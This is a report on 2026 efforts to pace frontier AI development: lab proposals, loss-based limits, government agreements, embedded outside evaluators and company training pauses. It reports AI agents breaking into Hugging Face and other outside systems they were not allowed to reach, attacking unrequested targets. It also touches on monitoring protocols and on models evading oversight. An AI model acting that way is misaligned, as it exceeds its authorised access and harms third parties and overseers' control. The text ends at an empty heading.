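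### From Davos to June

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused as well, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, who shared a panel with Hassabis, also wanted more time but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with America's geopolitical rivals. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's. He said the two of them could then work something out, but neither man proposed a limit.

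In *Built for broad benefit*, the plan OpenAI published on June 8, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organisation should eventually help the leading projects coordinate and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They didn't say who would decide when a slowdown was needed. Altman and two co-founders had been more specific in 2023, when they proposed a body with inspectors. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, was also more specific, because it set out conditions for a verified joint pause.

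The first goal in the same plan was to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki thought that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that AI research done by AI would soon determine the pace of progress. So OpenAI was asking for a way to slow AI development while building what it expected to speed it up most. It justified this by saying that people need AI's help to solve alignment, the hard research problem of getting AI to act as people intend. That argument holds only if AI speeds up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up everything else, and Altman and Pachocki gave no reason to expect that.

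### "Pacing the Frontier"

The staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

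The count by employer comes from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list saved on the first day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

About three-quarters of the signatures came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that officially endorsed the statement. Support was proportionally much lower at Google, which is far larger than either company.

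Amodei signed, but news reports did not name Altman, Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk among the signatories, although Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Some of their senior colleagues signed, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, but a chief scientist's signature doesn't commit the company. On the same day, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

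The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quoted comments they left on the statement's website. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The statement's wording was vague enough for all of them to sign, but it gave officials very little to enact.

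### Calls for an actual slowdown

In September Amodei went further than the statement. "We must slow the pace," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he did not want to halt training. He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

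He gave two reasons for changing his position. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

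Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. That is far longer than any delay the companies or the government had imposed by then. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June, a one-year delay would mean that the best model at any later date could handle tasks only an eighth as long as without the delay.

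His plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

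On September 21 OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and a way to fit national and international standards together, with the United States in the lead. Constantin reported that Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council the same month. The Council can bind every UN member, but it could do little without the agreement of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto its resolutions. Companies might also meet common standards without slowing down.

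People outside the companies have made more specific demands. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose writers include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. It recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies open about everything except their models' weights, according to Axios' *First look*. The nonprofit does not run an AI company, so it can't offer to slow one down itself.

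### Perplexity as a yardstick

At The Curve, a conference for AI executives, officials and researchers in October, several speakers suggested limiting how intelligent AI may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, thought this the most striking idea of the event, but noted that nobody yet had the means to enforce such a limit. The conference's rules stopped him from naming the speakers. (His fiancé works at Anthropic, as he disclosed.)

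*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Jakub Pachocki's November 22 proposal that labs adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

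Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Anyone testing it can then look up the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

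Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower is better for both. Stanciuc reports a score of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. She calls these figures perplexity, but perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so they must be loss.

Loss has some advantages as a measure of model capability. Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that ordinary benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, whereas loss has remained informative for years. As loss has improved, models have gained new skills, from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and, most recently, results on open problems in mathematics. Altman and Brockman called perplexity, which is calculated from loss, their "closest approximation of model IQ".

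### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considered loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on it.

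The measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
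| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could also game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), they could change how they train a model to make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

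Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pretraining to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These are good arguments against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two men are closer than the exchange suggests. In addition to loss, Kaplan would consider the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The drawback of testing finished models is that developers have already built them, whereas they can estimate loss before starting a large training run.

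A common limit would also be hard to set because each company measured loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall, but not the loss values themselves. The companies would have to measure loss on the same text, or the limit would have to be a different number for each company.

Limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable would avoid the need to measure intelligence. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work should count towards such a limit. They would exclude narrowly defined safety research and some product work, so companies could keep using their computers for those. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their projects.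 Such a rule would require someone to inspect how companies use their computers. Anthropic made a start in September by publishing figures on its own allocation of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

### No number, inspector or penalty

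Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and that later limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin noted what they left out:

- where the first limit should be
- who would check that companies kept to it
- what would happen to a company that did not

The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a company can't break a limit that has no number. Altman and Brockman's 2023 proposal for a yearly limit also had no figure, and three and a half years later they still had not given one.

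The proposal falls short of step 2 on the scale for results, since there is no draft agreement for a rival to accept or reject. But the exchange did produce some useful information, because two leading competitors published their loss figures within two weeks of each other, which labs rarely do.

### What governments agreed to

The US government did not want to slow AI development. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios.

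President Trump and AI company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence around the start of October. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. But the accord was only "morally binding", and at The Curve a few days later, Newton got the impression that the speakers did not think it was enough.

After a US-China summit in September, the US government announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help prevent a misunderstanding if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, but it would not require either country to train its models more slowly.

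Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

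The executives probably deserve little credit for this. Officials usually prepare such summits long in advance, and Amodei did not publish his call for coordination with China until September, the month of the summit. The Hugging Face break-in had given both governments their own reason to want a hotline. Their announcements also don't include the executives' main request, a way to verify that everyone has slowed down.

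### Whether the calls changed public opinion

Many Americans wanted slower AI development well before the chief executives asked for it. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

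Poll results depend partly on how the question is worded. After the 2023 pause letter, support for a pause was 58–61% in YouGov polls. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support and 25% opposition using wording they considered more neutral. A change of a few points between two polls may therefore reflect different wording rather than anything an executive said.

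None of these polls can show whether the 2026 calls changed anyone's mind. A chief executive's warning might be unusually persuasive because he is arguing against his own product. It might also fail because people distrust technology executives. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% did not trust them to regulate AI. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly showing people the same warning, attributed to either an executive or an academic.

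The executives have more room to make AI a higher priority for voters than to persuade more of them to support a slowdown. Support for a slowdown was broad, but AI ranked well down the list of issues in the survey that Rogelberg cited, and legislators can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

### "They could just stop"

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied to the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." Landymore made the same point sarcastically when Altman warned in November that AI needed limits.

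The usual explanation for why AI companies won't stop entirely is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals, but this doesn't explain the pace they choose. Each can decide how much of its computing power goes to safety research and how long it tests a model in-house, and could survive some delays. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

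Alex Bores thinks companies' lobbying is more revealing than their public statements. He said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote the same month that the company supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. They could both be right if OpenAI opposed an earlier version or wanted weaker audits. A company's public call for restraint doesn't show which rules it will accept.

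### Incumbents and share sales

Critics also suspect that the leading labs want to keep competitors out. This is more plausible for some kinds of slowdown than others. A cap on capability would tend to shrink the leaders' advantage, because companies further behind could keep improving until they reached it. A rule that required expensive proof of safety from every developer would be harder on small companies. Altman and Brockman's proposal has elements of both, since companies would have to demonstrate their safeguards to pass each limit. Its effect on competition would depend on details they have not supplied.

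Dave Karpf, writing about Amodei's September essay, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help advertise it. But a promise to sell the next version later does not usually attract investors. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, although six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company worth close to $1 trillion.

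Karpf's more important question was who should set the pace of AI development. Even a sincere executive has a conflict of interest in deciding how fast his own company may proceed, and the public can't vote him out.

### Whether China would wait

The economist Christian Catalini asked about the July statement, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signatories had not proposed that the US labs slow down alone, and had acknowledged that every company and country was under pressure not to. But his objection does apply to Amodei's second step, in which democratic countries could limit the pace before China agreed to do the same.

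Amodei proposes using export controls to preserve the American lead while companies slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This could justify a slowdown for as long as the lead lasts, but it is a weaker argument for the year or two Amodei wants, because by most accounts Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Tighter controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on the third step.

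Amodei still rejects a complete halt. In his November essay he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Bessent made almost the same argument against any pause, so officials who want to keep racing can quote Amodei to support their position.

### Whether officials should listen to lab heads

Some people who want a much stronger slowdown think governments should ignore the executives. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises policymakers who are convinced of the danger not to "give lab heads any sway". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, want a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence.

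The essay argues that executives cannot bring about a halt, because if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, his colleagues and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and other companies would carry on anyway. It also argues that any plan that needs the executives' consent will fail if they refuse, so an effective plan is probably one they would strongly oppose. The essay questions the executives' honesty too, and recommends asking experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance instead. If a government really does need a lab leader's input, it names Hassabis as the least bad choice.

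The second argument makes a persuasive case against requiring companies' consent. A limit that a company can veto would do little to constrain it, and the July statement's vague wording shows how much people may have to leave out to get the whole industry to agree. But the argument is a poor reason to ignore what the companies know. Outsiders could not have produced the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published, and they can't see how much research AI is doing inside a lab. A government could require every developer to hand over such figures, then set the limit itself.

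## Safety bodies and outside evaluators that AI companies fund or admit

For now, outsiders can examine a frontier developer only as far as the company allows. Since 2023 the companies have founded a joint safety body, paid for some independent research and, in late 2026, begun to admit outside evaluators. An outside body could slow development if it set a test, a model failed, and someone with authority acted on the failure. If nobody has to act, the test only produces a report. The nuclear and chemical industries both tried to police themselves after disasters, and their results differed largely because companies that did badly faced different consequences.

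### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the US utilities with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees describes how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other utilities, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the grades, but INPO's president would show them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, which embarrassed those whose plants had done badly. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs a utility money.

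In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had about one. The drop can't all be credited to INPO, because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened its rules over the same period. Safety also made money for reactor owners, since a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity, but an AI company that slows down may lose revenue.

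Grades alone did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed shut for two years. After the closure, INPO told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its two top executives left.

Utilities also had a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under a 1988 law, if an accident at any plant in the country cost more than that plant's own insurance covered, all reactor owners could owe up to $63 million for each reactor they owned. Because most utilities had local monopolies, they could share their methods without losing customers to one another.

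### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. Members reported on their own progress. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel anyone for failing to comply.

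Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using the toxic emissions that US factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each factory with others like it. In simplified form:

relative emissions = actual emissions ÷ emissions expected for a factory of that size and industry

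Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies that were dirtier than others in their industry were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more to improve their reputation than to be held to the programme's standards.

Later research found the same problem with pollution but fewer accidents. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants that did not join. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that joining cut accidents by roughly 70%.

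A likely explanation for that difference is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it and the reputation of the whole industry, while a little extra pollution from one factory passes unnoticed. Lack of sanctions can't explain it, since the programme had none for either problem. If AI companies behave similarly, they will work together to prevent embarrassing incidents much more readily than to slow the growth of capabilities.

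AI companies share some of the damage from one another's accidents. For example, the Hugging Face break-in led to calls to regulate all of them. But no law requires Google to pay for OpenAI's mistakes, and a company that has an accident may lose customers to its rivals.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the voluntary commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its work is to identify best practices, support scientific progress and help members share information. It publishes technical reports and guidance on biological risks, cybersecurity and companies' safety frameworks. The Forum recently released a framework on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and is taking public comments on it until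 December 21, 2026.

The Forum can't punish its members and, unlike INPO, it doesn't grade them. It has less power over them than the chemical association had under Responsible Care, because that association could at least require its members to adopt the codes. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually set tests that a model had to pass, which the Forum doesn't do.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information to detect Chinese rivals copying their models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each company loses money if rivals can copy its work cheaply, and each learns something by comparing suspicious accounts with the others, without having to give up revenue or delay a model.

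Companies would find it much harder to agree on a slowdown than on sharing information about attackers, because each would give up something immediately and have to trust that its rivals were doing the same. Sharing that information is also easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to hold back products. Still, a coordinated slowdown would need a channel for competitors to exchange sensitive information, and they now have some practice using one.

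### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can watch models during training. After Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting them, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

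Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR staff get company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and most details of its models' architecture.

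METR can publish its analyses without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories defined in advance. Anthropic makes the final decision about what belongs in those categories, and METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified. These are the most generous terms Anthropic has given any evaluator. The others get less information, and some need approval to publish.

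Anthropic likens METR to the government examiners who work inside large banks. METR has similar access, but a bank regulator can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish what it finds. Gyges (2026) objected in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October contract gives METR firmer publication rights, but Anthropic still decides whether a model goes ahead.

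METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report on misalignment. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. METR did not think Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the October review and did neither.

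In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The second finding bears directly on the speed of development, but it was uncertain, and METR had no power to make Anthropic respond to it.

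Readers also had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This was broader than the right in Anthropic's October announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants slower progress, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead.

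State law might eventually give such findings legal consequences. If an evaluator's report showed that a developer had broken its own safety plan, California could fine the developer under SB 53, though the fines are too small to stop a leading developer.

METR has also worked with several developers at once, as an evaluator would need to do to verify a joint slowdown. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

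### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, Goodfire studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a non-profit that investigates how models behave.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
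|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working alongside OpenAI's | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, plus training and monitoring records | Independent, but OpenAI may remove confidential information |
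| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

None of the four can stop a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

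The agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These restrictions could discourage employees from reporting problems that managers don't want to hear.

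OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz approved of the choice of assessors and was glad OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI's arrangement gives an outside evaluator a more direct route than Anthropic's to people who could act on a problem it finds. Transluce's complete, uncensored findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee has had the power to delay a model's release since 2024. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a delay could cost it money. And if the committee blocked only the release, OpenAI could keep training the model, as it did during the government's restrictions in June.

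### Company grants to safety research

Companies and their founders also pay outside researchers to study AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, which is worth a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund pays for independent research on the risks of frontier models and on ways to test for them.

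| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million | 2015 |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt | Grants for research on aligning superhuman AI | $10 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI | The Alignment Project, a British government research fund | $7.5 million | 2026 |
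| OpenAI | MATS, which trains safety researchers | Software access worth $120,000 | 2026 |

The grants since 2023 come to roughly $28 million, including the philanthropists' share. By comparison, Anthropic alone gave $40 million to the political group Public First Action in 2026. The grants could become much larger, because the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, though it did not say at the time how it would divide the money. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but that promise doesn't commit them to any particular cause.

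The AI Safety Fund also shows how an arrangement can lose its independence by accident. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the fund since, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. This research cannot stop a model by itself, but it could produce better tests for someone else to enforce.

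### Whether the money buys influence

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to avoid offending it. The best evidence comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay their own auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe how they randomly selected some factories for a different system for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the measurements.

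Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because several things changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on who paid the auditors. A state regulator also backed the audits, which gave factories a reason to care about the results.

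Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and pays it directly, which is the weakness that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is too big to depend on this one contract, but a harsh report could damage a product it has built into its own business.

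Anthropic acknowledges the problem. It says the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, and that it is paying because neither source of funding exists yet. With a valuation near $1 trillion, it could start a pooled fund itself, for no more than it costs to pay Accenture directly, and let someone else choose the evaluators.

Independent evaluators can find donors other than AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its funding comes from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. That gift was more than twice the amount OpenAI and its partners announced for the AI Safety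 Fund. It still has a tie to the industry, because Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Evaluators can get funding from other sources, but only AI companies can give them access to the companies' models. A company can use that access to influence an evaluator that takes none of its money, because an evaluator that criticises it too harshly may not have its access renewed. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, conceded that the group was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and listed free access to models among them. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

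METR's critical reviews suggest that it has not already lost its independence. In its May review, METR contradicted Anthropic's reasoning on a subject central to the company's plans, and Anthropic still let METR staff in five months later. However, METR has agreed each time with the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how either organization would act if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep training.

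A law could remove much of this pressure by guaranteeing access. Illinois's audit requirement will do this only partly, because companies will still choose their auditors. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company that disliked the government evaluators' findings could not end their access.

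## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can also pause its own training without a vote in Congress or a rival's consent. OpenAI did so twice between July and October 2026 and Anthropic did so once, each time after the company's AI agents had accessed outside computer systems they were not supposed to. The pauses covered only part of each company's work and, except for some individual projects, lasted a few weeks at most. Even so, they interrupted frontier model development, which neither the state laws nor the government's interventions in June had done. They are a useful baseline for judging the political routes, because a law that delays training by less than a few weeks achieves less than an executive can alone.

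### OpenAI's first halt

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

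A second problem extended the slowdown. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

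OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, about five weeks after the break-in became public. *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days after the hold ended, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said OpenAI would release the model soon. The company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI ended the halt once it had better isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. It now required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they had to pause the activity.

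These safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause itself did. The company estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. With a fixed number of computers, it could therefore run monitored models only about 83% as much (1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, it would lose about two months of that work, although it can make up for the loss by buying more computers or making the monitors use less computing power.

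### The second halt

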